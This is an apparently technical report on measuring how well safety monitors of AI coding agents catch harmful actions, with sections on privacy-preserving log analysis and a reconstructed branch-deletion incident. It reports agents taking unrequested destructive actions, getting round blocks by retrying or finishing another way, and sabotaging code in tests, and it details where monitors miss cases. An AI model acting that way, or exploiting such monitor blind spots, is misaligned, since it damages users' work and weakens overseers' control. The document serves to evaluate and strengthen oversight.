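| Precision | Share of flagged units that are harmful | 1,000 of 5,000, or 20% |
| Recall | Share of harmful units that the monitor flags | 1,000 of about 1,995, or 50% |
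| False-positive rate | Share of harmless units that the monitor flags | 4,000 of about 998,005, or 0.4% |
| False-negative rate | Share of harmful units that the monitor misses | About 995 of 1,995, or 50% |

Even with a false-positive rate of only 0.4%, four out of five flags are false, because harmless units outnumber harmful ones by about 500 to 1. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which used a model to find harm to pregnant women in police crash reports, had the same problem. When only about one report in a thousand describes a real case, a model has to be almost perfect on the other reports, or it will produce more false positives than true ones.

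The evaluator also has to decide how late a verdict can arrive and still count as a catch. *TriDrive* (2026), a study of systems that warn drivers of danger, counts an alert only if it comes between 10 seconds before an event begins and 3 seconds after. For an agent monitor, a block with the status "too late" should probably count as a miss if the evaluator is measuring how much harm the monitor prevents, and as a catch if the evaluator is measuring whether it recognises harm.

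### Why flagged units cannot reveal the misses

If the log covered only interventions, it would contain the 5,000 flagged units and none of the others. Reviewers could calculate precision from it, but not recall. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves this with a comparison. Two months could have identical flagged units, while every unflagged unit is harmless in one month and harmful in the other. Reviewers who read only flagged units would see the same evidence in both months, so no calculation could distinguish them. In the example, the monitor's recall could be anything from 0.1% to 100%.

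High precision can hide missed cases. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) examined a language model that labelled job advertisements as remote or not. A researcher who checked only a sample of the advertisements labelled "remote" would have found nearly all of them correct, but would not have learned how many remote jobs the model had missed.

Reading 2,000 unflagged units narrows the range, but with only two misses found, it is still wide. The 95% interval (a range from a method that captures the true value at least 95% of the time) runs from roughly 120 to 3,600 total misses, so recall could be anywhere from about 22% to 89%.

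Even if all 2,000 units had been harmless, the month could still contain up to about 1,490 misses, at 95% confidence. To rule out more than 100 misses, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 unflagged units and find no harm in any of them. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also prove that no method can do much better than this without further assumptions, even if reviewers label every flagged unit too.

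Small samples also tend to make the monitor's recall look higher than it is. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) points out that the usual estimate of recall is biased because it is a ratio of uncertain numbers. If the month really had 995 misses, the true recall would be 50%, but about 13.5% of samples of this size would contain no misses and give an estimate of 100%. The average estimate over all possible samples would be about 57%.

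Even a low rate of reviewer error can distort the estimate of misses. If reviewers wrongly call one harmless unit in 1,000 harmful, they will produce about two false findings in a sample of 2,000, as many as the example found in total. A second reviewer should therefore check every apparent miss. Undecided cases can distort the estimate even more. If reviewers could not decide about another 20 units and all 20 were harmful, the estimate would rise from 995 misses to nearly 11,000, and recall would fall to about 8%. Readers would not see this possibility if the report dropped undecided cases from the count without saying so.

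### What blocking hides

Reviewers can often judge a command by reading it. For other decisions, only the outcome shows whether the monitor was right, and a block prevents the outcome. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it with bail decisions. If a judge releases a defendant before trial, the court can later see whether the defendant turned up or committed another crime, but nobody can find out what a defendant kept in jail would have done.

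In the 2018 talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat describes retraining a model that the payments company Stripe used to block card fraud. After a year in use, the model was retrained with the same method, but the new version did much worse. Manapat attributes this mainly to the data rather than to cleverer criminals, because a blocked payment never leads to a customer's complaint and so never appears in the data as fraud.

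Stripe solved this by letting a small random share of suspicious payments through. In Manapat's invented example, the model scores 1,000,000 payments and would normally block the 100,000 that score above 50. Stripe allows 5% of those, or 5,000, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each allowed payment stands for 20, so the model would have caught about 80,000 frauds. Another 10,000 frauds scored below 50 and went through. Recall is therefore 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%.

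A payment company can set a monthly budget for the fraud it lets through, but an organisation can't reasonably let an agent delete shared branches at random to see whether anyone needed them. It could instead run some blocked commands in a copy of the project. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system called Caper. Before each decision, Caper runs the command in an isolated copy and records which files and connections it touches, then discards the changes if a model rejects them.

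The wording of a command may not be enough to label it correctly. In one example, a user asks an agent to remove build files and recompile, and the agent proposes "make clean && make". In one project the command deletes only files that the software can regenerate, but in another it deletes the source code and its history. A reviewer who saw only the command would have to give both cases the same label. Running the command in an isolated copy has limits too. Caper cuts off the network, so it could record an attempt to contact the Git server, but not what would have happened to the nine branches there.

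### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

A random sample of unflagged units is almost entirely harmless, but if the monitor saves scores, reviewers can sample more heavily where misses are more likely. Suppose 20,000 of the unflagged units scored just below the threshold and the other 975,000 scored much lower. Suppose also that reviewers read 1,000 units from each group and find 45 harmful ones in the first group and none in the second.

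They can't simply pool these results. Forty-five in 2,000 is 2.25%, which would imply more than 22,000 misses. Instead, they have to divide each finding by its inclusion probability, the known chance that reviewers would select that unit:

estimated misses = sum, over all harmful units found, of 1 ÷ inclusion probability

A unit near the threshold had a 1 in 20 chance of selection, so each miss found there counts as 20, and 45 count as 900. The evaluator estimates recall by dividing the weighted number of harmful units the monitor caught by the weighted number of all harmful units. *Counting the Uncounted* used this weighting after sampling heavily from the reports its model classified with the least confidence.

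The log must store the inclusion probability with each reviewed unit, because nobody can reliably work it out later. It may be the product of two probabilities. If the software saves the text of 1% of allowed commands and reviewers read one in five of those, each command had a 0.2% chance of review, so each reviewed command stands for 500 allowed ones. Heavier sampling near the threshold has to begin when the software decides which text to save, since reviewers can read only saved text.

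If the month really contained 900 misses near the threshold and 95 elsewhere, this design would cut the typical error of the estimate from about 700 misses to about 330, for the same amount of reading. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) reports a similar gain from simulating both methods 1,000 times on notes of meetings with businesses, in which few paragraphs concerned wages. Grouping the paragraphs by the model's score reduced the spread of the recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014.

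*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) explains that inaccurate monitor scores make the sampling less efficient but do not bias the result, because people still decide which items break the rules.

The method is weakest for harm that the monitor scores as clearly harmless. If a sample of 1,000 low-scoring units contains no harm, the full low-scoring group could still contain up to about 2,900 misses, at 95% confidence. One harmful unit in the sample would add 975 to the estimate and more than double it. Stripe had the same problem with its running estimates of precision and recall. A single allowed payment with a very high score could carry a weight of 10,000, so the estimates jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the 90-day window.

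Weighting also cannot correct for a group that reviewers never sample, as *TriDrive* notes. If an allow rule exempts some commands from the monitor, those commands have no score and could easily be left out of every group. Reviewers should sample them separately, or the report should state that the recall figure excludes them.

A small sample gives a wide interval even when the design is careful. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) used 180 labels, 60 from each of three groups, to check a classifier of the security rules that developers write for Claude Code. The labels had weights from 2.40 to 63.18. One recall estimate was 67%, with an interval from 52% to 87%.

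The two people who labelled those items saw neither the classifier's verdict nor each other's answers. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026), an audit of face-recognition data, also hid the scores from its reviewers and showed them the cases in random order. Reviewers of a monitor should work the same way, because someone who knows that a command was blocked may look for a reason for the block.

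### Auto mode's published error rates

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for auto mode on three sets of actions. The full pipeline is the fast filter followed by the reasoning stage.

| Test set | Measure | Fast filter alone | Full pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | False-positive rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | False-negative rate | 6.6% | 17% |
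| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | False-negative rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 0.4% corresponds to about 40 false blocks, which is enough for a fairly precise figure. Anthropic doesn't explain how it established that the 10,000 calls were harmless, or say whether they include file reads and other calls that normally skip the classifier. If they do, the false-block rate among the calls the classifier checks would be higher.

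The 17% is much less certain. Nine misses out of 52 would be 17.3%, and the 95% confidence interval (Wilson's method) runs from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic would need roughly 220 actions to estimate a rate of this size to within five percentage points. Wu and colleagues cite the figure simply as 17%, which is probably how most readers will see it.

The 6.6% is puzzling because no whole number of misses out of 52 actions gives that rate. Three misses would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. Anthropic may have averaged several runs of the classifier on each action, but its description does not mention this. Averaging would reduce the effect of the model's randomness, but the result would still depend on the same 52 actions, so it would do little to narrow the interval.

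How the actions were chosen matters as much as how many there were. Anthropic took them from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set contains no dangerous action that everyone overlooked. If overlooked actions are subtler, the classifier would probably miss a larger share of them too.

Anthropic also tuned the fast filter to catch more than the reasoning stage on what appears to be this same set. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari warn against this, because labels used to design a system can no longer give a guaranteed measure of its errors, and fresh ones are needed. The filter's 6.6% is therefore probably somewhat optimistic.

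Apollo Research's later test partly avoided this problem. After Anthropic changed the classifier in response to one batch of attacks, Apollo tested it on another batch that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Apollo designed these attacks to defeat the classifier, so Anthropic cautions that the miss rates do not apply to ordinary traffic.

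A monitor's precision, the share of its blocks that are correct, depends on how common dangerous commands are as well as on both error rates. A monitor with auto mode's rates would have a precision of about 68% if one command in 100 were dangerous, but about 17% if one in 1,000 were.

The filter had flagged most of the dangerous actions that auto mode missed, but the reasoning stage had cleared them. An evaluator without scores could therefore look for misses by treating cleared flags as the group near the threshold and sampling them heavily.

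Wu and colleagues tested auto mode independently but used an OpenAI model as the classifier, so their results concern auto mode's design more than the product. They hid harmful code inside tools that an agent had good reason to run. Each of the 102 dangerous tasks had a "safe twin" with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so any block of a twin was a false positive.

Harm occurred in 35.3% to 94.1% of the dangerous tasks under the six existing systems, including auto mode, and in 7.8% under Caper. Caper blocked 1.0% of the twins. The harm rates are not miss rates, because an agent may never attempt the harmful act. Wu and colleagues designed both Caper and the tasks, and ran each task only once per system.

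### Overrides, complaints and later flags as labels

Careful review takes a lot of work, so an evaluator may want to use labels already in the log, and user overrides are the most tempting. Suppose that in the example month users overrode 80% of the 4,000 false blocks and 20% of the 1,000 correct ones, for a total of 3,400 overrides. An evaluator who counted every overridden block as an error and every other block as correct would report a precision of 32%, when the true figure is 20%.

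Reviewers can correct this with a modest sample. Suppose they read 200 overridden blocks and find that 94% were false, then read 200 of the 1,600 blocks that nobody overrode and find half were false. Weighting each result by the size of its group gives about 4,000 false blocks, which brings the estimate back to 20%.

Many false blocks never lead to an override. According to Anthropic, an agent that is wrongly blocked usually retries once and finishes the task another way. The user may not notice, so the lack of an override is weak evidence that the block was correct.

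An approval is also weak evidence that a command was harmless, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous ones. A rejection is more informative, but someone may reject a harmless command because it is slow or because they changed their mind.

Complaints can reveal misses, but only those whose harm somebody noticed, and they take time to arrive. Stripe leaves about 60 days between a payment and its use in training, because cardholders may need that long to spot a fraud. Counting misses without a similar delay will make a monitor seem to have improved in the latest month. The inclusion probability of a complaint is also unknown, so cases that reach reviewers this way belong in a separate count.

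Labels from a system that flags sessions for review have a related weakness, because the share of flagged sessions that are harmful depends partly on how many harmless sessions the system flags. Anthropic reported serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Suppose each mode had the same total number of sessions, including 63 harmful ones. If the system flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, it would produce the same percentages even though the two modes were equally safe. Anthropic would have to publish the total number of sessions in each mode to rule this out.

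### Shadow runs and stored scores

In a shadow run, a new monitor judges real inputs and the software records its verdicts without acting on them. The live monitor judges the same inputs, so reviewers can compare the two monitors by reading only the cases where their verdicts differ.

Suppose the live monitor flags 1,000 units that the new one doesn't, of which 50 are harmful, and the new monitor flags 500 that the live one doesn't, of which 120 are harmful. The new monitor catches 70 more harmful units and raises 570 fewer false alarms. Reviewers learn this by checking those 1,500 units, but they still don't know either monitor's recall, because both may have missed the same harmful units.

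Stored scores let an evaluator compare thresholds without running a model again. Manapat gives an example with four payments whose outcomes Stripe observed. A legitimate payment with a score of 10 and a fraudulent one with a score of 45 each have a weight of 1, because Stripe allows every payment with a score below 50. A legitimate payment with a score between 50 and 62 has a weight of 4, and a fraudulent one with a score of 65 has a weight of 5.

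| Block payments that score above | Weight blocked | Fraud within that weight | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 6 | 60% | 100% |
| 50 | 9 | 5 | 56% | 83% |
| 62 | 5 | 5 | 100% | 83% |

In this tiny example, moving the threshold from 50 to 62 would remove the false alarm without missing any more fraud. With real data, the evaluator would need thousands of payments and an uncertainty interval around each figure.

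Both methods assume that the recorded events would have happened anyway, but interventions change what people and agents do next. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies deployed systems that hide some outcomes and also alter later behaviour.

In the branch session, the agent issued the second delete command only because the monitor had blocked the first. A more permissive monitor would have allowed the first, so the agent would never have issued the second. An evaluator who replayed the log through that monitor and counted both commands would credit or blame it for an event that would not have happened.

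A stricter monitor creates the opposite problem. Suppose it would have blocked commands 10, 11 and 12 in a session where the live monitor allowed all three. Claude Code hands decisions back to the user after three blocks in a row, so the rest of the session would have gone differently. The agent might not even have issued command 11 if command 10 had been blocked. The comparison is therefore reliable only up to the first verdict that would have changed what the software did.

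To measure the effect on whole sessions, an organisation can randomly assign each session to the old or new monitor and let both monitors intervene in their assigned sessions. The log should record each assignment and its probability. Manapat similarly recommends randomising whole payment sessions, because someone whose card is declined may try it ten times in a row, and those attempts are not independent. If developers learn from one session how to phrase requests in the next, the organisation should randomise by developer instead of by session.

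The same dependence affects the intervals, because two misses from one session provide less information about the monitor than two from different sessions. One remedy is to resample the data many times, drawing whole sessions each time, and see how much the estimate varies. *TriDrive* resamples by driver, keeping all the events from one driver together.

### OpenAI's comparison with employee reports

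OpenAI said that its internal monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported, along with others that people might not have noticed, according to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026). This counts in the monitor's favor, because a monitor that missed what employees could see would be inadequate, but the comparison tests the monitor only on cases that people noticed.

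Suppose agents misbehave in 100 sessions. Twenty cases are obvious, because the agent breaks something or announces what it has done, and employees report all of them. The other 80 are subtle, and employees report none. If the monitor flags all 20 obvious cases and 30 of the subtle ones, its recall is 50%, even though it caught every case that employees reported.

A small number of reports also leaves the monitor's miss rate uncertain. If employees had reported 20 cases and the monitor had flagged them all, it could still miss up to about 14% of cases of that kind, at 95% confidence. With 100 reports, the limit would be about 3%. Tarre's account gives the volume of monitored traffic, tens of millions of interactions over five months, but not the number of employee reports.

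OpenAI also reported about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none of the highest severity from real conversations. Many of the moderate alerts came from its own staff deliberately testing the system. The absence of severe alerts is reassuring only to the extent that the monitor would recognise severe misconduct, and alerts alone can't show whether it would.

OpenAI acknowledged it could not yet confidently measure false-negative rates on varied real traffic without more targeted tests. In one such test, agents tried to sabotage changes to code, and the latest monitor caught every attempt. The evaluators could calculate recall directly because they knew how many attempts there were. However, OpenAI said the test was easier for the monitor than real work in several respects.

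OpenAI's current system is a better starting point because it sends the reviewing model a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag. Each harmful case found in that sample represents about 20, which gives an estimate of how many the probes miss. The estimate would leave out cases that the reviewing model also misses, so people would still need to read a random sample of the activity that neither flagged.

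## Analysing logs without exposing private content

An evaluator can answer many questions about a monitor without reading anyone's text, so it helps to work out first which data each question needs.

| Question | Data needed | What leaves the restricted environment |
|---|---|---|
| How many commands did the monitor block, and how long did the checks take? | Routine record | Nothing, because nobody opens the text |
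| Would a new monitor have reached different verdicts? | Saved text, read only by software | A few counts |
| Was a disputed block correct? | Saved text, read by a person | One label |
| What kinds of harmless work does the monitor block? | Saved text from many sessions | Counts by category, or written summaries |

### Running a new monitor inside the content store

Suppose the company wants to replace its monitor. Under the capture and retention rules suggested earlier, the content store holds about 135 blocked commands and 270 randomly sampled allowed ones. Reviewers have already judged 27 of the blocks correct and 108 false.

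An engineer copies the new monitor into an environment that can read the content store but has no outside connection. Software decrypts each case, assembles the input the new monitor would receive and records its verdict. Any written reasons stay in the store because they may quote the input. This method works best with a model the company can run itself, since using a model hosted by another company means sending the text outside the environment.

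The engineer receives only a short report. It might show that the new monitor repeats 25 of the 27 correct blocks and 40 of the 108 false ones, and blocks one of the 270 saved commands that the old monitor allowed. That one command represents about 100, because the software saved only 1% of allowed commands. The new monitor would remove 68 false blocks and lose two correct ones, but it might also add about 100 blocks that could be correct or false. A person would have to read the sampled command to find out whether it was harmless, and a single case gives a very uncertain estimate.

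The engineer can't test a monitor that reads more than the store holds, such as the full list of branches.

An engineer allowed to run any monitor could use one to search the store, by writing a rule that "blocks" any text containing a chosen name. Someone outside the engineer's team should therefore approve each monitor before it runs. The environment should release only counts of fixed labels, because a written reason, or even a score with many decimal places, could leak parts of the text.

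When a verdict is disputed, an approved reviewer reads the relevant items inside the environment and picks a label from a fixed list. Only the label leaves the environment, and the reviewer's notes stay inside with the text.

### How totals can reveal one person

Many organisations release only totals for groups above a minimum size, but this doesn't always protect individuals. Suppose one report shows that 12 of a company's 40 developers overrode a block in October, and another shows that 11 of the 39 developers in the main office did. Both groups are large, but anyone who subtracts one total from the other learns that the only remote developer overrode a block.

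Hiding small categories can fail in the same way. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the example of 100 conversations, of which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. The "high" category is left out because it is too small to publish, but readers can infer that it contains the one remaining conversation. Anthropic treats this inference as a privacy harm only if it leads to a disclosure about an identifiable person or group.

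### Adding noise to a count

Differential privacy limits how much any published result can depend on one person. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition, which in its simplest form is:

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E]

Here x and x′ are two data sets that are identical except that one includes a record the other lacks. To protect a person, the designer treats everything from that person as one record. M is the procedure that produces the result, and E is any set of possible results. A smaller privacy parameter ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. At ε = 1, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with the person's data as without it, or the reverse. Many systems also allow a tiny probability, δ (delta), that this limit fails.

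Software can meet the definition for a count by adding Laplace noise, a random number that is usually close to zero and equally likely to be positive or negative. The noise has a standard deviation of √2 times the most that one person can change the count, divided by ε. The table shows the effect at ε = 1.

| Most that one person can change the count | Standard deviation of the noise | Published figure for a true count of 12 (95% of the time) | Published figure for a true count of 1,200 (95% of the time) |
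|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 9 to 15 | 1,197 to 1,203 |
| 20 | 28 | −48 to 72 | 1,140 to 1,260 |

Each person can change the number of developers who overrode a block by at most one, so the first row applies. Suppose a colleague thinks there is a 50% chance that the remote developer overrode a block. Even if the colleague knows what each of the other 39 did, seeing the noisy total can raise that estimate to at most 73%.

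The number of overrides is harder to protect because one developer may override dozens of blocks. The software has to cap each person's contribution, for example at 20, and add the noise shown in the second row. Someone with 60 overrides then counts as 20, which makes the total too low. It could be far too low if a few people account for a large share of overrides, as in the hospital studies.

Repeated releases weaken the protection. Under the simplest rule, the privacy parameters add up, so 52 weekly reports at ε = 1 give a total of 52. If the true count stayed at 12 all year, a reader could average the reports and reduce the noise to a standard deviation of about 0.2, which would reveal the exact count. To keep the yearly total at 1, the company would have to add noise with a standard deviation of about 74 to each report, which would make a count of 12 useless but leave a count of 1,200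 useful.

The company can avoid much of this privacy loss by reporting less often. It can also republish an old noisy figure without any further loss. Losses from separate counts don't add up if the teams counted have no members in common, because each person affects only one count.

Adding random noise to counts suits reports that many people will read. An engineer checking whether the monitor missed two dangerous commands or none needs the exact count, and access controls protect that better than noise does.

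### How Clio summarises conversations

An engineer can't tell from counts alone what kinds of harmless work the monitor keeps blocking. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes an Anthropic tool that can help them find out. First, a model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, under instructions to leave out private details. Software then groups similar answers into clusters and drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. A larger model writes a title and a short summary for each remaining cluster. Finally, a model rates the summaries for privacy and the software removes those that fail. An analyst sees the summaries and totals but not the conversations.

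Anthropic used Clio to look for errors in its safety classifiers. A model rated how concerning each conversation was, and Tamkin and colleagues compared the average rating in each cluster with the share of conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71. Where the two measures disagreed, the researchers found that the classifiers had wrongly flagged job applications, programming questions related to security, and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons. The classifiers had also often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

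This gives engineers good leads but not reliable error rates. The comparison treated the model's ratings as correct, although they only broadly agreed with human ratings on 200 conversations. Clio also can't find a serious failure that happened only once, because a single conversation doesn't form a cluster.

In tests on nearly 20,000 invented conversations about ordinary subjects, Clio placed 94% under the right broad topic. Human reviewers judged 96% of its summaries of 200 real conversations to be accurate.

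To test for leaks, Tamkin and colleagues used a model to check for private information at each stage of a run on 5,000 real conversations. It found some in about 10% of the original conversations, 1.5% of the individual summaries and none of the cluster summaries. The same model was right 98% of the time in a separate test with known answers, but the researchers had made the private examples in that test by inserting fictional details such as names and addresses. The result may therefore be weak evidence that the model can detect ordinary details that identify someone only in combination.

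The leak test also doesn't cover every use of Clio. For safety investigations, Anthropic removes the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts.

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. The groups received only the output of Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, after Anthropic staff had read every cluster description. A team at Imperial College London then spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed, although it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project.

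Anthropic warns against using cluster sizes to estimate how common a problem is, because two runs on the same conversations produce different clusters. The wording of a question can also lead a model to report problems that don't exist. If an engineer asks a model why each block was wrong, it will give a reason for every block, including the correct ones. The question needs to include an option such as "the block was correct".

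### Leaks in model-written summaries

A model told to leave out private details has to decide which details are private. The summary "a developer deletes old branches before a colleague leaves on Friday" contains no names, but anyone on the developer's team would recognise it. Requiring a minimum number of sessions per cluster doesn't prevent this if the summary includes a detail from only one of them.

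In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested whether an attacker could cause such leaks deliberately. They ran a local copy of Clio on public chats mixed with invented medical conversations. The attacker knew a few facts about the target and could add conversations to the data. With Claude models, 1,000 public chats and one known symptom, the stronger of two attacks identified the target's disease in 39% of cases, compared with 22% for guesses made without Clio's output.

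The attack worked less often on larger collections. In a test with 100,000 chats and an attacker who knew five symptoms, a version of the attack that guessed only when the evidence was clear named the disease in 2% of cases. All of those guesses were correct.

Across four families of models, 163 summaries revealed the target's disease, and the model that checks summaries for privacy flagged none of them. It gave more than half of them its highest privacy rating, on the grounds that they contained no names and that age and gender are common information. The model that writes the summaries and the one that checks them can both fail to recognise the same private details, so a second check may add little protection.

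Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical. An attacker would have to plant conversations without knowing the study's dates or questions, and the planted text would have to survive random sampling and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that giving outside researchers access means some people will have both the motive and the knowledge to try. The Imperial College audit doesn't settle this, because its team worked only from finished results.

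The risk to any one Claude user is probably small, but the risk is greater for a company that summarises its own monitor's log. It may have only a few hundred saved cases, and a curious employee can add sessions to the log and may know when the next analysis will run.

Fixed categories are safer than free text because a category name can't contain a sentence from a conversation. According to Annamalai and colleagues, OpenAI's system for studying how people use ChatGPT sorts conversations into predefined categories and publishes only results that combine 100 users. Subtracting one published total from another can still expose someone in a rare category.

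### Summaries with a formal guarantee

Liu and colleagues built Urania, which follows roughly the same steps as Clio but adds noise. The software groups conversations with a differentially private method and adds noise to the size of each group. A model then chooses up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list, and the software adds noise to the keyword counts. Another model writes the summary from only the most common keywords. Because that model never receives the conversations, the privacy guarantee holds even if it fails to follow its instructions.

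The noise removes a lot of detail. Liu and colleagues measured how many topics from a non-private version also appeared in Urania's summaries. Urania covered 72% of the topics with a total privacy parameter of about 17, but only 8% with a parameter of about 5, which the researchers call high privacy. Even at that setting, a result could be roughly 150 times as likely with a given conversation as without it. The guarantee covers one conversation at a time, so it is weaker for someone who contributes many.

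A weak guarantee can still make an attack less reliable. When Annamalai and colleagues attacked Urania with its parameter set to 25, between 15% and 51% of the attacker's confident guesses were correct, depending on the model, compared with 100% against Clio. With the parameter set to 50, between 58% and 100% were correct. Kairouz worked on both papers, so the comparison is not independent.

A company with about 400 saved cases has too few for this method because the noise would hide almost everything. It would probably learn more, at less risk, by having one approved reviewer read the cases and report counts by category.

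Differential privacy protects what an organisation publishes, but the organisation can still read the original text. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes a system that processes conversations inside secure hardware, so even the provider sees only totals, with a formal privacy guarantee. This could work for statistics about how a monitor is used, but not for an appeal, where a person has to read the text.

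### Samples from people who opted in

An organisation can also ask people for permission to study their sessions in full. Anthropic's comparison of manual approval with auto mode used flagged sessions only from accounts that had opted in to data use for training and analysis. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. One measured the severity of the harm, with 0 for a fully reversible local change, 7 for damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 for irreversible harm to a whole company. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

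The second scale matters because a harmful action that the user requested is weak evidence of the agent's judgement. The earlier figures of 6.3% for manual approval and 2.4% for auto mode cover only sessions with harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested. Anthropic says the gap held at every severity level it tested.

Suppose a company wants to know how many sessions contain a false block. If it uses only sessions from people who opt in, this can bias the result, because those people may differ from those who don't.

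| Type of project | All sessions | Sessions from people who opted in | Share with a false block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 4,000 | 2,000 | 5% |
| Work | 6,000 | 600 | 15% |

The true share is 11% across all sessions but only 7.3% among the sessions the company may read, because people with confidential work opted in less often and the monitor blocks their work more.

The routine record can reveal part of this problem because it covers everyone. If it shows the type of project, the evaluator can count each personal session in the sample as two and each work session as ten, which brings the estimate back to 11%. The evaluator can also compare figures such as session length, block rate and override rate between people who opted in and those who didn't. A large difference suggests that the sample is unrepresentative.

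Similar figures are reassuring but don't prove that the sample is representative. Among people with work projects, those who handle clients' secrets may be the least likely to opt in, and the routine record may not show who they are.

Anthropic's comparison could have this kind of bias. If the most careful users of manual approval also tend to refuse data use, the sample excludes them and manual approval looks worse than it is. The bias could also run the other way. Anthropic did not report how the opted-in accounts compared with the rest, though it could probably check this from routine data.

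Consent from one person doesn't cover everyone in the text. The developer could agree to let researchers read the branch session, but Priya and the two clients would have had no say. So an organisation should still replace names in a consented sample and restrict who can read it.

### Synthetic replacements

A company could have a model write artificial sessions instead of using real ones. These are useful for checking that the software saves every field, or that the redactor removes a planted password. The designer also decides which commands are dangerous, so the correct answers are known.

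They are much less useful for estimating how a monitor performs in practice. If half the commands in a test set are dangerous, a monitor with auto mode's published error rates will have a precision above 99%, compared with the 17% calculated earlier for work in which one command in 1,000 is dangerous.

The model that writes the test data may also write poor examples of the behaviour that matters most. Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,488 invented conversations about harmful subjects, and its accuracy fell from 94% to 84%. They attribute part of the fall to the test data, because the model was evasive about such subjects when writing it. An evaluator who saw only the lower score could easily blame the system under test.

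Testing questions on real conversations from another source can also mislead. Before running their studies, the outside groups in Anthropic's pilot tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats they could read. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and Anthropic reports that some questions that worked well on it produced misleading categories on Claude conversations. These errors were hard to catch because nobody could check the categories against the original text.

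An artificial version of the branch session could keep the vague request and the nine deletions while changing every name. But a model writing it from scratch might leave out the colleague's departure, since the command makes sense without it. A reviewer would then not know that the deletion had a deadline, or have a clue to whose work might be at risk. If the model works from the real session and keeps the departure, Priya's team may still recognise her, so the artificial copy needs the same protection as the original.

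## Reconstructing an incident from the log

Priya has complained that two branches with her unfinished work disappeared, and she wants to know how. An investigator has to work that out from the log entries for one session, because error rates and summaries aren't enough to answer her complaint.

### The complete record of the branch session

Eight records cover the session. The table shows them as they would appear to an investigator with approval to see the exact times.

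| Record | Main contents | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| A. Request | 14:01:52, position 1. A person, D-12, wrote the message stored as T-90417 | Agent's harness |
| B. Proposed action | 14:02:11.300, position 4. U-481: delete nine remote branches in project P-3 | Tool gateway |
| C. Monitor's view | Items 1, 2 and 4. A filter removed item 3, the list of authors and dates | Monitor's software |
| D. Verdict | Configuration C-19. Filter: flagged; reasoning stage: block. Rule: Git Destructive. Reason: R-481 | Monitor's software |
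| E. Block | 14:02:14.330. Gateway dropped the command before it started. Commit numbers of all nine branches saved | Tool gateway |
| F. Override | 14:03:39. D-12 allowed one retry of U-481, 18 seconds after the command and rule name appeared | Agent's harness |
| G. Execution | 14:03:44.190, position 7. U-484, a retry of U-481, started under override F. Commit numbers match those in E | Tool gateway |
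| H. Result | 14:03:45.020. The server deleted all nine branches | Tool gateway; the Git server's own record agrees |

The investigator can reconstruct the sequence of events from these records and the text she is approved to read, marking each statement as recorded, inferred or unknown.

| Statement | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Someone using D-12's account asked for a clean-up of old branches | Recorded | A |
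| That person was the developer | Inferred | Nobody else normally uses the account |
| The agent took the nine names from the server's list | Inferred | All nine appear in item 3, which arrived just before the command |
| The monitor judged the command without the authors and dates | Recorded | C |
| The monitor blocked it because the request was vague | Inferred | R-481, which may not be the real cause |
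| The block worked | Recorded | E |
| The developer read all nine names | Unknown | F shows only that they were on her screen |
| She knew that two branches held unfinished work | Unknown | Nothing in the log bears on this |
| The retry deleted the same versions that the block had protected | Recorded | E, G and H |

The investigator should state the basis for each inference so that someone else can reject it. For example, the agent could have found the nine names in a file of standing instructions rather than in the server's list. She can ask the developer about the unknowns but should keep the answers separate from the log, because the developer is recalling a week-old decision and now knows it caused harm.

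Together, the records also suggest that the approval screen contributed to the deletion. The list named Priya as the latest author of two branches, but the developer's approval screen showed only the command and the rule name. Adding the authors to that screen might prevent a similar deletion, whether or not the developer was careless.

### Removing one field at a time

If the log lacked the state version, which here means the commit numbers in records E and G, the investigator couldn't tell whether Priya added the work before the block or between the block and the retry. An administrator would also lose the easiest way to restore the branches, since Git can recreate a branch from its last commit number if the server still has that commit.

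If the log omitted the policy version, C-19, nobody could tell whether the monitor followed its rules. Suppose the company released an exception for inactive branches on the day of the session. The block would be correct under the old rules but could be an error under the new ones. The time of the verdict wouldn't show which rules the monitor was using, because computers install updates at different times.

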